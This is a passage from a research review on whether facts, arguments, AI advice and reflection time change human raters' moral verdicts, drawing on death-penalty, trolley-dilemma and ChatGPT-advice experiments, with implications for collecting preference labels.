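Suppose two raters begin at 3 ("somewhat in favor") on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 means very strongly opposed. Both think there is an 80% chance that executions deter murder, and a model gives them evidence that lowers this to 30%. One of them cares about deterrence, and her verdict moves by 0.4 points for every ten-percentage-point change in that belief, so she ends up at 5 ("somewhat opposed"). The other is a retributivist who gives deterrence no weight, so he stays at 3. Both understood and accepted the evidence, and they would get the same score on a knowledge test.

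Clarke and colleagues tested the predicted effect of information about innocence in a randomized experiment. They gave 320 criminal justice students in Michigan one of three essays, which took about ten minutes to read. One said there was little evidence that the death penalty deters violent crime. Another covered innocent people sentenced to death and included researchers' estimate of one exoneration for every five to seven executions. The control essay described general reasons for punishing criminals. The table uses the same seven-point scale, and higher numbers mean more opposition.

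| Essay | Before | After | Change | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.36 | 3.42 | +0.06 | |
| Innocence | 3.53 | 4.07 | +0.54 | +0.48 |
| Deterrence | 3.16 | 3.54 | +0.38 | +0.32 |

The share in favor of the death penalty fell from 55% to 46% among students who read about innocence, and stayed at 65% in the control group. Clarke and colleagues concluded that innocence matters more than deterrence, because only the innocence group differed significantly from the control group afterwards. But the students who read about deterrence were more favorable to begin with, and the deterrence essay produced two-thirds of the net shift that the innocence essay did. The 0.16-point difference between the two shifts has a standard error of about 0.12 if answers varied equally in both groups, so it could easily be due to chance.

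Lambert and Clarke (2001), in *The Impact of Information on an Individual's Support of the Death Penalty*, used the same kind of essays with 730 Michigan students. Cox reports that innocence was again the only subject to produce a significant drop in support. The samples may overlap, and Clarke and colleagues did not analyze retributivists separately. Their results show that facts about innocence can reduce support, but don't show that those facts change retributivists' minds.

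The rebound in Bohm's classes is better evidence for the premise account. Kennedy-Kollar reports that after the course, more students agreed that the quality of a defendant's lawyer affects who is sentenced to death. Two to three years later, both agreement with that statement and support for the penalty had returned to their original levels. This would be expected if the belief had changed students' support for the penalty and then faded, but also if students had gone along with their instructor on both questions and then stopped.

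A relevant fact can fail to change a rater's judgment because the rater already believes it. In a survey of 500 Californians by Ellsworth and Ross (1983), about 46% of the death penalty's supporters thought that innocent people had been executed. A fact can also fail to matter because it concerns a reason that the rater gives but that doesn't affect their judgment. Thomas, in *Eighth Amendment Challenges to the Death Penalty*, linked public support to the beliefs that some crimes deserve death and that executions deter. Yet most people in the survey said they would keep their view even if they turned out to be wrong about deterrence. Ellsworth and Ross suspected that people often choose such reasons to justify a position they hold on other grounds. If so, a researcher cannot learn the weights in the formula by asking people for their reasons.

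People can also accept that a fact is bad without blaming the death penalty for it. Clarke and colleagues cite a survey of 707 students in which 63% of supporters believed that innocent people had been executed, and 61% said it was unacceptable to execute any innocent person. Those figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% of supporters must have held both beliefs. They may have thought that the courts needed fixing, which is consistent with supporting the penalty. Someone supplying facts would be wrong to regard them as ignorant.

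The more direct tests of the account gave mixed results. Strong retributivists barely changed their views in the experiments by Vidmar and Sarat and by Bohm and colleagues, as the account predicts when the facts are mostly about deterrence and discrimination. But the account also predicts that other supporters of the death penalty will change their views, and in the study by Lee and colleagues they did not. Cox gave 362 students short passages about one or more problems with the death penalty, and how retributive the students were did not explain how much their views changed.

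Studies also disagree about which facts have an effect. In Cox's experiment, students' views changed significantly after they read about the cost of the death penalty or about discrimination against poor defendants, but not after they read about innocence, race or deterrence. Harmon and colleagues found more opposition among students who correctly answered questions on cost, deterrence and the tendency of societies to abolish the penalty, but they also found no link with innocence. Both lists are weak evidence, because Cox found that the type of information made no significant difference to the amount of change, and Harmon and colleagues tested 18 questions, so about one would look significant by chance.

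Even a clear pattern would not have fully supported Marshall's view, because a retributivist who knows all the facts may still support the death penalty. In *Gregg*, Marshall argued against pure retribution on the ground that killing someone because they deserve it denies their dignity. That may be right, but it is an argument against a moral premise, and someone can reject it without being uninformed.

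### Two lectures, both made of facts

Most of these experiments took for granted that the facts about the death penalty count against it. According to Kennedy-Kollar, the essays that Vidmar and Sarat used contained no counterarguments, and researchers had looked only for supporters who changed their minds. In *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and its Antithesis* (2010), Kennedy-Kollar and Mandery tested for changes of opinion in both directions. Their participants were 187 undergraduates in ten introductory classes at John Jay College of Criminal Justice in New York. Five randomly chosen classes heard a lecture for the death penalty, and the other five heard one against it. Each lecture took two class periods and covered the same seven topics: deterrence, religion, retribution, preventing further crimes, cost, innocence and race.

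The two lectures sometimes used the same data. A federal study of murderers released from prison in 1994 found that police rearrested 53 of them for another homicide within three years. The lecture in favor of the death penalty gave that number, while the lecture against it gave the percentage, 1.2%. Both lectures also mentioned that appeals courts had overturned a large share of death sentences because of errors at trial. One presented this as proof that the system catches its mistakes, and the other as proof that it makes too many.

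The lectures cited different research on deterrence. The lecture in favor of the death penalty cited a 1975 study by the economist Isaac Ehrlich, who estimated that each execution might have prevented eight murders, though the lecture acknowledged that some other studies had found no effect. Marshall had already attacked Ehrlich's estimate in *Gregg* because the evidence for it disappeared when critics left out the last five years of data. The lecture against cited comparisons between neighboring states with and without the death penalty. Anyone supplying "the facts" about deterrence has to decide how much of this dispute to include, and a rater can't check that decision in ten minutes.

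Average support for the death penalty rose in both groups, because people who had opposed it became less opposed, whichever lecture they heard. People who had supported it did not change significantly, even after two periods of facts against it. If the facts all pointed one way, the lecture against the death penalty should have reduced support, and if listeners simply followed the lecturer, the two groups should have moved apart, but neither happened.

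Regression to the mean may explain part of this. If most students favored the death penalty, the opponents started further from the average and had further to move back toward it. But regression alone would leave each group's overall average unchanged, and both averages rose. The study had no group that heard an unrelated lecture, so we can't tell how much would have changed anyway. Also, only ten classes took part, and students in the same class may resemble or influence each other.

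The students who softened were largely opponents who, at the start, had agreed with retributive statements or thought the death penalty served some useful purpose. Both lectures explained retribution and deterrence at length, so hearing either one may have made students more aware of these premises in its favor. That would fit the premise account, but it would also mean that the subjects a lecture raised mattered more than which side its facts supported.

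This makes it hard to treat a change of view after receiving facts as movement towards an informed verdict. The death-penalty opponents in Kennedy-Kollar's study heard the kind of facts Marshall had in mind, then moved in the opposite direction from the one he predicted. The source gap, the part of a shift that depends on who supplied the help, also appears to have been small. A small gap would usually be reassuring, but here it seems to mean that students were not responding to the differences between the two sets of facts.

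### When people read evidence for both sides

An experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) suggests that giving raters evidence from both sides, as a remedy for selective facts, could make disagreement worse. They recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it, and showed them evidence both for and against deterrence. As Cox recounts, both groups moved further toward the view they already held. The usual explanation is biased assimilation, in which people accept evidence that suits them and look for faults in evidence that doesn't.

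Kennedy-Kollar's review describes later studies that found the same tendency on other subjects. In one, people who read identical summaries of the Kennedy assassination became more confident in the theory they already held. In another, participants with and without prejudice against gay people judged invented research to be better conducted when it agreed with their views.

Later death-penalty studies have not reliably reproduced the polarization. The course that Harmon and colleagues studied presented both sides, and opposition rose slightly on average. Kennedy-Kollar and Mandery used one-sided lectures, so they did not repeat the 1979 experiment, but their results still fit poorly with its findings. If people accept only what suits their views, opponents who heard the case against the death penalty should have become more opposed, but they became less so. Supporters resisted the lecture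 against it, as biased assimilation predicts, but the favorable lecture did not make them significantly more supportive.

It seems likely, then, that people often judge evidence by its conclusion, but less likely that reading both sides usually drives them apart. Researchers should still measure each side's shift separately, because the net shift can be zero even when the two sides have moved apart.

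### Estimating what informed raters would say

Nobody in these experiments became fully informed. Even after a semester, the average score in the study by Harmon and colleagues rose only to 64%. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg adopt Marshall's idea that researchers might use statistics to estimate what people would believe under more ideal conditions from what they say under ordinary ones.

To estimate raters' informed verdict, a researcher randomly assigns them to receive no information, some, a moderate amount or a lot. All the raters then judge the same cases. The researcher fits a curve to the four groups' verdicts and extends it beyond the largest amount of information anyone received. The end of the extended curve is the estimate.

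Suppose that 70% of raters with no information approve of a policy, against 62%, 58% and 56% in the groups with one, two and three pages of facts. Each page has half the effect of the one before. If that continues, approval levels off at 54%, and a majority of fully informed raters would approve. But a researcher could also fit a straight line to the same figures:

approval = 68.4% − 4.6 × (number of pages)

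At six pages, the line gives 41%, a minority. With 100 raters in each group, each percentage has a standard error of about five points, so the data can't show which is right. The estimate depends on an assumption about people who know more than anyone in the experiment.

The method also assumes that longer material is more complete. If a supplier drew all three pages from the abolitionist lecture at John Jay, the curve would lead to the verdict of people who had heard the full case for only one side. Raters must also understand what they read, or the groups will differ more in reading time than in knowledge. Measuring knowledge directly helps, but people who happen to know more may differ in other ways from people who know less. Harmon and colleagues found that students who scored higher at the end of the course were more opposed to the death penalty, but people who already oppose it may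 learn such facts more readily. Random assignment is meant to rule out that explanation.

A single curve can also hide differences in how people respond. In the classes that Bohm and colleagues studied, support barely changed among strong retributivists but fell by 16 points among the others. The estimated verdict of "the informed public" would therefore depend on the proportion of strong retributivists in the sample. Separate curves for the two groups would avoid this and show whether they still disagree when both are well informed.

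What counts as full information also changes over time. Clarke and colleagues note that researchers published most of the important work on wrongful death sentences in the 1990s, after Bohm's students had finished his course. A curve fitted to those students' answers in 1988 could not have accounted for this later work.

The existing studies also don't suggest that more information reliably has more effect. Support for the death penalty among students fell by nine points after they read a ten-minute essay on innocence. After 40 hours of classes, it fell by 26 points one year and five the next, and the semester-long class that Lee and colleagues studied did not turn students against the penalty. These experiments used different students, teachers and facts, so their results can't be compared directly. Cox's experiment allows a fairer comparison. One group read about five problems with the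 death penalty, and other groups each read about only one of them. Students who read only about cost changed their views significantly, but those who read about all five problems did not.

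## Arguments against the rater's first verdict: do the reasons do the work?

A fact can change a moral verdict only if it bears on something the rater already cares about. An argument can challenge what the rater cares about, or how they have applied it, so it might change a verdict that facts would not. But a rater who reads an argument against their first verdict also learns that somebody disagrees with it. If they then change their verdict, the cause could be the argument's reasons or just the disagreement.

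### Four explanations for one changed label

A rater gives the kidney to patient A because A has three dependents. She then reads a model's argument that this is unfair to childless people, and switches to B. The argument may have raised a consideration she had missed. Or she may have said earlier that doctors shouldn't prefer married patients to single ones, and the argument made her notice an inconsistency. She may also have deferred to the model because she assumed it knows more about ethics than she does. Or she may have found the choice so unpleasant that any recommendation was a relief.

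The label is "B over A" in every case, but its meaning depends on why the rater switched. If she deferred to the model or wanted relief, she would probably have stayed with A had the model argued for A, so the label mostly reflects the model's view. If she had missed something or contradicted herself, the label is closer to her own considered view. Even then, the model has some influence, because she could also have resolved the contradiction by deciding that marriage should count after all.

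### Reasons and counterexamples written by people

Experiments with human-written reasons suggest that people rarely change their minds. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) asked participants to choose between two options in moral dilemmas, evaluate some reasons and then choose again. One group saw only reasons for the option they had picked, another saw only reasons for the alternative, and a third saw both. People who read only opposing reasons changed their choice more often than people who read only supporting ones, but the effects were consistently small. Whichever reasons they read, participants were more likely to keep their first choice than to change it.

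Everyone read reasons and chose twice, so the ordinary tendency to answer differently the second time affected all the groups. However, supporting reasons may have made people less likely to change their verdict, in which case the comparison overstates the effect of the opposing reasons. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the opposing reasons' content from the effect of learning that there is a case for the other side. Since the combined effect was small, neither can have had much effect in these dilemmas.

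According to Stanley and colleagues, biased evaluation explains part of the resistance. Participants rated the reasons for their own choice more favorably than the reasons against it, much as people in the death-penalty studies found fault with unwelcome evidence. A developer therefore shouldn't rely on raters to report whether an argument against their verdict was good.

People may be more responsive when two of their own beliefs conflict. *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) used the Transplant dilemma, in which a doctor could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Nearly everyone thinks this is wrong, yet most people also agree that, in matters of life and death, one should do whatever is necessary to save the most lives.

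In the first experiment, participants judged six short stories and then rated their agreement with that principle on a slider from 0 to 100. The last story was Transplant for one group and a story with no moral content for the other. Among the 67 people who came back later that day, those who had judged Transplant agreed less with the principle, by 0.79 standard deviations right after the stories and 0.59 about six hours later. In a second experiment, some participants rated the principle only after the delay, so they had no earlier rating to repeat. Among these participants, a randomly chosen person who had not read Transplant had a 67% chance of agreeing more strongly than a randomly chosen person who had, where 50% would mean no effect.

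Nobody argued with these participants or recommended an answer, which rules out deference and relief as explanations. It is less clear that they noticed a contradiction. Horne and colleagues acknowledge that some people may not have had killing in mind when they read "whatever means necessary". The dilemma showed those people a case they had overlooked, so either way the participants were responding to a reason.

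But participants lowered their agreement with a principle, whereas a developer usually collects verdicts on cases. A rater who rejects the transplant and then gives up the principle has resolved the conflict without changing any verdict. Verdicts on cases can also change. *Human Realignment* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, 2025) cites an experiment by Kelman and Kreps in which people were less willing to divert a runaway trolley from five people toward one when they also considered pushing a man in front of it.

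That kind of result is weaker evidence of reasoning than it first appears. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, a 2024 critique, examines the philosophers Kumar and Campbell's claim that people change their moral opinions when they notice inconsistencies. It finds that they cite three papers for this, all about order effects, in which the verdict on a case depends on which case people judge first. A wish to be consistent could produce an order effect. But the reasons are the same in either order, so if reversing the two cases would have reversed the raters' verdict, it's hard to credit that verdict to the reasons.

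Longer exposure to arguments may work in yet another way. Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, attribute students' changed views to a change in how they judge. If that is right, an argument could affect a rater's verdict by making them trust their first reaction less, even if they found none of its premises convincing.

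### Advice with the reasons taken out

The most direct way to test whether reasons matter is to delete them and keep the recommendation, as Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl did in the second of two experiments with ChatGPT.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, asked the newly released chatbot several times, in slightly different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it. The researchers then showed each participant, all American adults, one of six of these answers along with a trolley dilemma. In the switch version, someone can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the bridge version, someone can stop it only by pushing a stranger onto the track. Half of the transcripts named ChatGPT as the source, and the others credited the same words to "a moral advisor".

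The advice influenced verdicts in both dilemmas, and in the bridge dilemma it reversed the majority. When the supposed moral adviser favored pushing the stranger, 72% of participants approved, compared with 17% when the adviser opposed it. When ChatGPT was the named source, the figures were 63% and 25%, so the advice strongly affected even people who knew it came from a chatbot. The difference between the two sources fell just short of statistical significance.

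Participants didn't realize how much the advice had affected them. Asked what they would have thought without it, 80% said they would have given the same verdict. But these imagined verdicts still differed in the direction of the advice, whereas they would have been about the same across groups if participants had been able to discount it. Participants more readily suspected that others had been influenced, with only 67% thinking the other participants would have given the same verdict without advice. A developer who doesn't record a rater's first verdict can't recover it by asking the rater afterwards.

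The effects may be somewhat inflated, because Krügel and colleagues analyzed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who correctly identified both the adviser and the advice. This criterion was more likely to exclude people who had skimmed the transcript, and the transcript presumably influenced them less.

The preregistered follow-up in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) used the bridge dilemma and two of the original answers. Some participants saw a full answer, and others saw a version with the one sentence of advice but without the sentences arguing for it. The analysis covers 1,269 people who identified the adviser and the advice correctly. The table gives the share who approved of pushing the stranger. The source gap is half the difference between the two shares.

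| Named adviser | Form of advice | Approve after advice to push | Approve after advice not to push | Source gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser | With reasons | 75% | 18% | 28.5 |
| Moral adviser | Without reasons | 78% | 19% | 29.5 |
| ChatGPT | With reasons | 70% | 27% | 21.5 |
| ChatGPT | Without reasons | 77% | 23% | 27 |

Participants followed advice without reasons at least as readily as advice with them. None of the differences between the two forms was statistically significant. That alone doesn't show that reasons had no effect, but the samples were large enough to make a large benefit unlikely. Averaged over the two advisers, adding reasons changed the source gap by about −3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −8 to +1, calculated from the percentages and group sizes.

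People rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible when it came with an argument (3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6) than when it didn't (3.29), but they were no more likely to follow it. Among people who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT found it more plausible than those who thought it came from a moral adviser, although the words were identical. Krügel and colleagues think that people first adopted the advice and then looked for a justification, and that because they didn't regard ChatGPT as much of a moral authority, they told themselves that its advice made sense. Another possibility is that people expected little from a chatbot in 2023 and gave it credit for exceeding their expectations.

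Krügel and colleagues conclude that advice offers an easy escape from a moral dilemma. The abstract of the published version, *Justification optional*, is more cautious: advice "might offer users an easy way to escape". The caution is appropriate because the experiment didn't test whether advice brought relief. It had no easy dilemma to compare with the hard one, and nobody asked participants whether the advice made the choice less unpleasant. Some may have used the advice because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

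The choice of dilemma also limits what the result shows about reasons. Anyone who reads the bridge dilemma can see that saving five people means killing one man, so a chatbot that spells this out adds little. Someone who reads only the recommendation can easily work out the argument for it, and may even be persuaded by that argument. The experiment shows that stating reasons made no difference where they were already obvious. Stating them might make a difference in the kidney case, where a rater may not know what seven years on dialysis means for a patient.

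### Disagreement without an adviser

People can change their judgments without anyone recommending a verdict. In an experiment, Chen and colleagues showed participants how forum users had voted on everyday disputes. After seeing only the vote, participants in the minority changed their verdict or lost confidence in 27.3% of cases, compared with 7.9% for those in the majority and 5.3% for a comparison group that saw no votes.

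So most participants in the minority did not change their verdicts. But the difference of about 22 points from the comparison group is large for a display that contained no reasons, and an argument against a first verdict conveys similar information about disagreement. A vote is also some evidence, because a participant who learns that most people think someone behaved badly might reasonably suspect that they have overlooked something. In their written explanations, some participants accepted the vote as relevant, while others dismissed it because they didn't care what other people thought.

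Judgments also weakened among participants who saw only how certain each side was, and not how many people were on it. This happened in 18.5% of cases when the opposing side was more certain than the participant's own, and in 5.3% when it wasn't. AI-supplied arguments can sound confident whether or not they are good. If a model's counterargument is both well reasoned and assertive, a researcher needs to vary its tone separately from its content to find out which influenced the rater.

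### Counterarguments from a model

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, came closer to the procedure a developer might use, because they recorded a first verdict and then argued against it. They tested 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 adults aged 65 to 83 in Japan. Participants rated the act in each of the two trolley dilemmas on a six-point scale. An experimenter then reminded them of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT writing a counterargument from five perspectives. Participants read the counterargument aloud and rated the act again.

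Tamura and colleagues' participants crossed the midpoint 32% of the time in the switch dilemma and 37% in the bridge dilemma. That is much more than Stanley and colleagues' results would suggest, but Tamura and colleagues had no group that judged again without a counterargument. Other studies give a rough idea of what such a group might have done. Chen and colleagues' comparison group weakened its judgments about 5% of the time within one session, and 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint after about a week in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study. If between 5% and 14% of Tamura and colleagues' participants would have reversed anyway, the procedure accounts for between 18 and 32 percentage points. This is only a guess, because the dilemmas, scales and people differed.

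Even if the guess is right, the reasons may be only part of why participants reversed their verdicts. Participants also learned that ChatGPT disagreed with them, and had to recite its argument in front of the experimenter. They might have reversed as often after reading only that it disagreed. No one heard the counterargument from a human, so the results can't show that AI was especially persuasive.

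Reversal was more common among participants who had found the original judgment difficult and, in the switch dilemma, among those who had been less confident. General trust in AI and earlier use of chatbots did not predict reversal, which is some evidence against deference to AI. The link with difficulty is weak evidence for relief, because these participants had already made their choice and the counterargument reopened it. A simpler explanation is that judgments on close calls are unstable. The same people might have reversed more often than others if the experimenter had just asked them twice.

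Older participants reversed their verdicts more often than younger ones (39% against 23% in the switch dilemma, and 41% against 32% in the bridge dilemma), though the overall age difference was not quite significant. Among the older adults, those who reversed in the bridge dilemma scored lower on nine of ten cognitive tests. Tamura and colleagues suggest that these participants relied on the model to avoid hard thinking. They may instead have had more to learn from the counterargument, if higher scorers had already considered its points. The study wasn't preregistered, and the age groups also differed in their experience with language models, which 84% of the younger adults but only 12% of the older ones had used before.

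### An experiment in which reasons mattered

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), a study from a neuroscience laboratory at the Russian bank Sberbank, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Krügel and colleagues. In the study, 165 people, split into four groups, judged 18 moral dilemmas. One group joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same scripted answer. Another heard a supposed AI system announce its answer in a robotic voice. A third heard the AI add a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimizing harm. The fourth received no outside answers. In 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answer went against what most people consider right.

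Participants conformed more to the AI when it gave reasons than when it didn't, by 0.80 standard deviations. The AI with reasons had about as much influence as the six actors, and the difference (0.22) was not significant.

Participants gave each answer aloud and also wrote it on a private form. Spoken and written answers differed 56% of the time in the group with the actors, but only 2.6% of the time with the AI that gave reasons. Most of the conformity to the actors therefore seems to have been for show, while people who agreed with the AI apparently meant it, at least at the time. This is another reason for developers to collect verdicts in private.

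This experiment had about 40 people per group and was much smaller than Krügel and colleagues' follow-up. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the scripted answers favored saving more lives or respecting rules. Both results may still be right. Krügel and colleagues used advice that many people find defensible either way. Venerina and colleagues' AI gave answers that sounded wrong, and in interviews some people who heard no reasons decided that the AI needed more training. When a recommendation is surprising, a reason may stop people from dismissing it as a mistake.

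That still doesn't establish that the content of the reasons persuaded people. The interviews, which Venerina and colleagues treat only as illustrations, hint at several explanations. One participant had thought an act categorically wrong until the AI pointed out that all the potential victims were in the same position, which seems to be a consideration the participant had missed. Another agreed that the AI knew more about morality than they did. A third said that choosing would have been harder without it. An AI that mentions the principle of double effect may influence people because they examine the principle, or because the term makes the AI sound learned.

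### What deference would do to the labels

If raters often defer to a model, its moral leanings will show up in their verdicts. Figures from Engel and colleagues can help estimate the size of this effect, although nobody in their study received advice. They put 41 moral dilemmas to three OpenAI models, all now old, and compared the answers with existing data from people. Intervening in these dilemmas typically meant sacrificing some people to save more. On average, the models chose to intervene 64% of the time, compared with 52% for people.

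Suppose that a fraction f of raters simply adopt the model's answer and the others keep their own:

assisted share = (1 − f) × human share + f × model share

If f is 0.3, the average share who would intervene rises from 52% to 55.6%. This average shift is small, but people and models disagree more on some dilemmas. Where they are 62.5 points apart, Engel and colleagues' threshold for poor alignment, the same amount of deference would move the raters' verdicts by about 19 points.

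Instructing the model to take a different moral view might not prevent this. In one condition, Engel and colleagues told the models to treat human dignity as absolute and never weigh lives against each other. GPT-4 mostly did not follow the instruction, though the later o3-mini did. Newer models may be easier to steer, but raters who defer to the model would then be deferring to whoever wrote the instruction.

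### Comparison groups that could credit the reasons

To find out how much of a shift in verdicts is due to the reasons given, researchers need to compare a good argument with several weaker forms of help. In the following example, which uses invented figures, all raters give a first verdict, see one of four things, and judge again.

| What raters see before judging again | Share who change their verdict |
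|---|---|
| An unrelated text | 8% |
| A statement that the model disagrees | 20% |
| The same statement with weak reasons | 26% |
| The same statement with strong reasons | 30% |

Of the 22-point difference between the top and bottom rows, 12 points appear when raters learn only that the model disagrees, another 6 appear when it offers reasons of any kind, and only the last 4 depend on whether the reasons are good. A researcher who tested only the conditions in those two rows would probably attribute the effect to the argument.

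The weak reasons should match the strong ones in length, tone and conclusion, so that they differ only in how well they support the verdict. In the kidney case, a strong reason for B might be that seven years is more than many patients survive on dialysis. A weak one might be that B's hospital has handled transplant cases for longer than A's. Researchers should check the difference in strength with people who don't know which verdict the reasons will be used to support, since raters tend to prefer reasons for their own side. They also still need a group that gets no reasons, because a bad argument may put people off a conclusion they would otherwise have accepted, which would make the strong argument look more persuasive than it is. Studies of reflection have also varied argument strength and thinking time together.

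A study would need about 2,000 raters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point difference between weak and strong reasons, and about 330 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a 10-point difference. A study the size of Tamura and colleagues' could easily miss a real effect of argument quality.

Giving another group the same text but attributing it to a human shows whether people respond to AI in particular. It can't show that they respond to reasons, because Krügel and colleagues found similar effects for both sources even when the advice contained no reasons. To test for deference, researchers could credit the argument to someone with no special authority, such as a randomly chosen participant. Raters who were persuaded by the argument itself should still find it persuasive. To test for relief, researchers could let some raters decline to answer. If people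 follow advice mainly to escape a hard choice, fewer should follow it when they can decline.

None of these studies had the full set of comparison groups. Krügel and colleagues removed the reasons and varied the source, but did not test weak reasons or include a group without advice. Venerina and colleagues compared an AI that gave reasons with one that didn't, but their human majority never gave reasons. Tamura and colleagues had none of these comparison groups.

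Researchers can also look for signs that a rater has understood the argument. Before showing it, they could ask raters to list what they have considered. If an argument works by supplying something new, raters who hadn't listed that point should change their verdicts most. Afterwards, researchers could present new cases without help. A rater who was persuaded that seven years on dialysis is a long time should give more weight to an eight-year wait in another pair, but shouldn't start to favor patient B when both patients have waited six months. A rater who had merely gone along with the model would have no reason to make that distinction.

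## Time to reflect: what slower moral judgment changes and what it leaves alone

Giving raters time to reflect is the least intrusive kind of help. It may also affect how well facts and arguments work, since a rater with three seconds to respond to an argument can hardly check whether it is a good one. But researchers have used "time" to mean quite different things, and experiments on one of them are a poor guide to the others.

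### A delay, an instruction or an afternoon

A forced delay stops people from answering for a set time, but they may not spend that time thinking about the case. An instruction to think carefully lets people set their own pace, but it also hints at how the researchers want them to behave. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, warns that such instructions may therefore cause considerable experimenter demand.

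People can also spend hours looking things up and talking to others before they make a judgment. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, call these slow judgments. They define slow judgments by how long people take and whether they use outside information, not by the kind of thinking involved, so a quick judgment can still be analytical.

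If a rater spends a free afternoon reading about survival on dialysis and phoning a nurse, a change in verdict might come from the facts or the nurse's opinion rather than the extra time. The Canadian death-penalty study had the same ambiguity because its two weeks included reading and group discussion. Controlled experiments on moral judgment have mostly tested instructions and delays of seconds or minutes.

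### Does slow thought override first reactions or defend them?

The best-known account of what time does is the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process model. In this model, a person who imagines pushing a stranger off a bridge to save five others has an immediate emotional reaction against it. Weighing one death against five is slower and takes effort, but it can override the reaction. People with more time should therefore accept more sacrifices, particularly those that involve physical force.

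By contrast, Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model, as summarized in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016), holds that automatic emotional reactions produce most moral verdicts and that reasoning typically justifies them afterwards. If so, a rater with more time would mostly give the same verdict and defend it better. The paper also describes a third view, from Gürçay and Baron, that both responses come to mind at once and compete. On this view, which one prevails depends on the person and the dilemma, so extra time would not consistently push verdicts in one direction.

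If Greene is right, quick labels overstate raters' attachment to rules, and a developer could expect slower labels to correct this. But if Haidt is right, the developer would pay more for slower labels that rarely differ from quick ones. Even on Greene's account, the slower verdict is not necessarily better. De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, criticizes the assumption that deliberate thought is correct by definition.

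### Hurried groups and unhurried groups

The clearest support for Greene came from Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*. They gave ten dilemmas to 67 psychology students in Basel, who spent about 27 seconds reading each one. Half the students then had eight seconds to say whether the act was right, and the others had to wait three minutes before answering. In a second experiment, with 80 students, they set no time limits but told one group to answer quickly and intuitively and the other to deliberate for as long as they liked.

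Time made a significant difference only in dilemmas where someone uses force on a victim as a means of saving others, such as throwing a person out of an overcrowded lifeboat. The table gives those results and some from a much larger experiment by Tinghög and colleagues, who tested 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States.

| Experiment | Less time | More time | Accept the harm with less time | Accept the harm with more time |
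|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suter and Hertwig, first | At most 8 seconds | 3-minute wait | 48% | 69% |
| Suter and Hertwig, second | Told to be quick | Told to deliberate | 50% | 68% |
| Tinghög and colleagues, bridge dilemma | At most 35 seconds | At least 35 seconds | 25% | 15% |
| Tinghög and colleagues, all four dilemmas | At most 35 seconds | At least 35 seconds | 48.6% | 45.3% |

The students whom Suter and Hertwig told to deliberate took only 12 seconds on average, but they accepted the harm about as often as students who had waited three minutes. Another 34 students, who spent three minutes on a distracting task and then answered intuitively, also accepted it about as often. It seems that hurrying changed the answers, and that about ten seconds was enough to prevent this.

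The hurried students split almost evenly. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, object that researchers read such a split as half the people reasoning one way and half the other, when random answers could equally produce it. Guessing can't fully explain the split here, because the same hurried students accepted 79% of the harms that were side effects of using force, but it may have contributed in the harder dilemmas.

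In the larger experiment, people with more time were less willing to push the stranger, which is the opposite of what Greene's account predicts. The 35-second limit seems to have included reading time. If people read as fast as the Basel students, they had about eight seconds left to decide, and some may not have taken in the whole dilemma. Tinghög and colleagues tested whether time pressure makes people rely on intuition, using a jellybean puzzle with a tempting wrong answer. About 34% of hurried people chose that answer, against 18% of the others. But they ran this test in a separate session with limits of seven and 20 seconds, so it doesn't show that the 35-second limit had the same effect.

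Rehren combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. Some used time limits, delays or instructions, and others made careful thought harder by tiring or distracting people. On average, more opportunity to think raised acceptance of the sacrifice by 0.06 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12). For a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, that is about three percentage points. Even this may be too high, because small studies with results against Greene's account seem to be missing from the published literature. One standard correction for that lowers the estimate to −0.02.

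Defenders of the dual-process model can reply that many of the studies failed to change how people thought. But even in the studies that checked for this change and found it, the average effect was only 0.11, or about five points. The effect averaged 0.03 in dilemmas involving physical force, where Greene expects it to be largest. *Pulling the lever in a hurry*, a more recent experiment, found that time pressure did not affect people's choices.

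More time can change moral judgments even when its average effect is near zero. In Rehren's analysis, about 81% of the variation in results was between different measurements within the same study, and only 2% was between studies. In Tinghög and colleagues' results, for example, people with more time were ten points less likely to accept pushing the stranger, but five points more likely to accept throwing an injured person out of a lifeboat. A developer who slows raters down should expect some labels to change, but can't rely on a general theory to predict which way.

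Trolley problems may also give people unusually little to think about, because they fit in a paragraph and the numbers are obvious. Someone comparing kidney patients on nine features, or checking a long answer from a model, has more to overlook in a hurry, so time could matter more for those tasks than these experiments suggest.

Slow answers are not necessarily thoughtful ones, so recording how long raters take and keeping only the slow answers may not replace asking them to reflect, though it would be cheaper. Tinghög and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 26 experiments in which response time did not reliably predict the type of verdict. They also cite work suggesting that people slow down mainly when the options are close. The kidney studies fit that pattern, so a developer who kept only the slow answers would probably be selecting close calls.

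### A quick answer and a slow one from the same person

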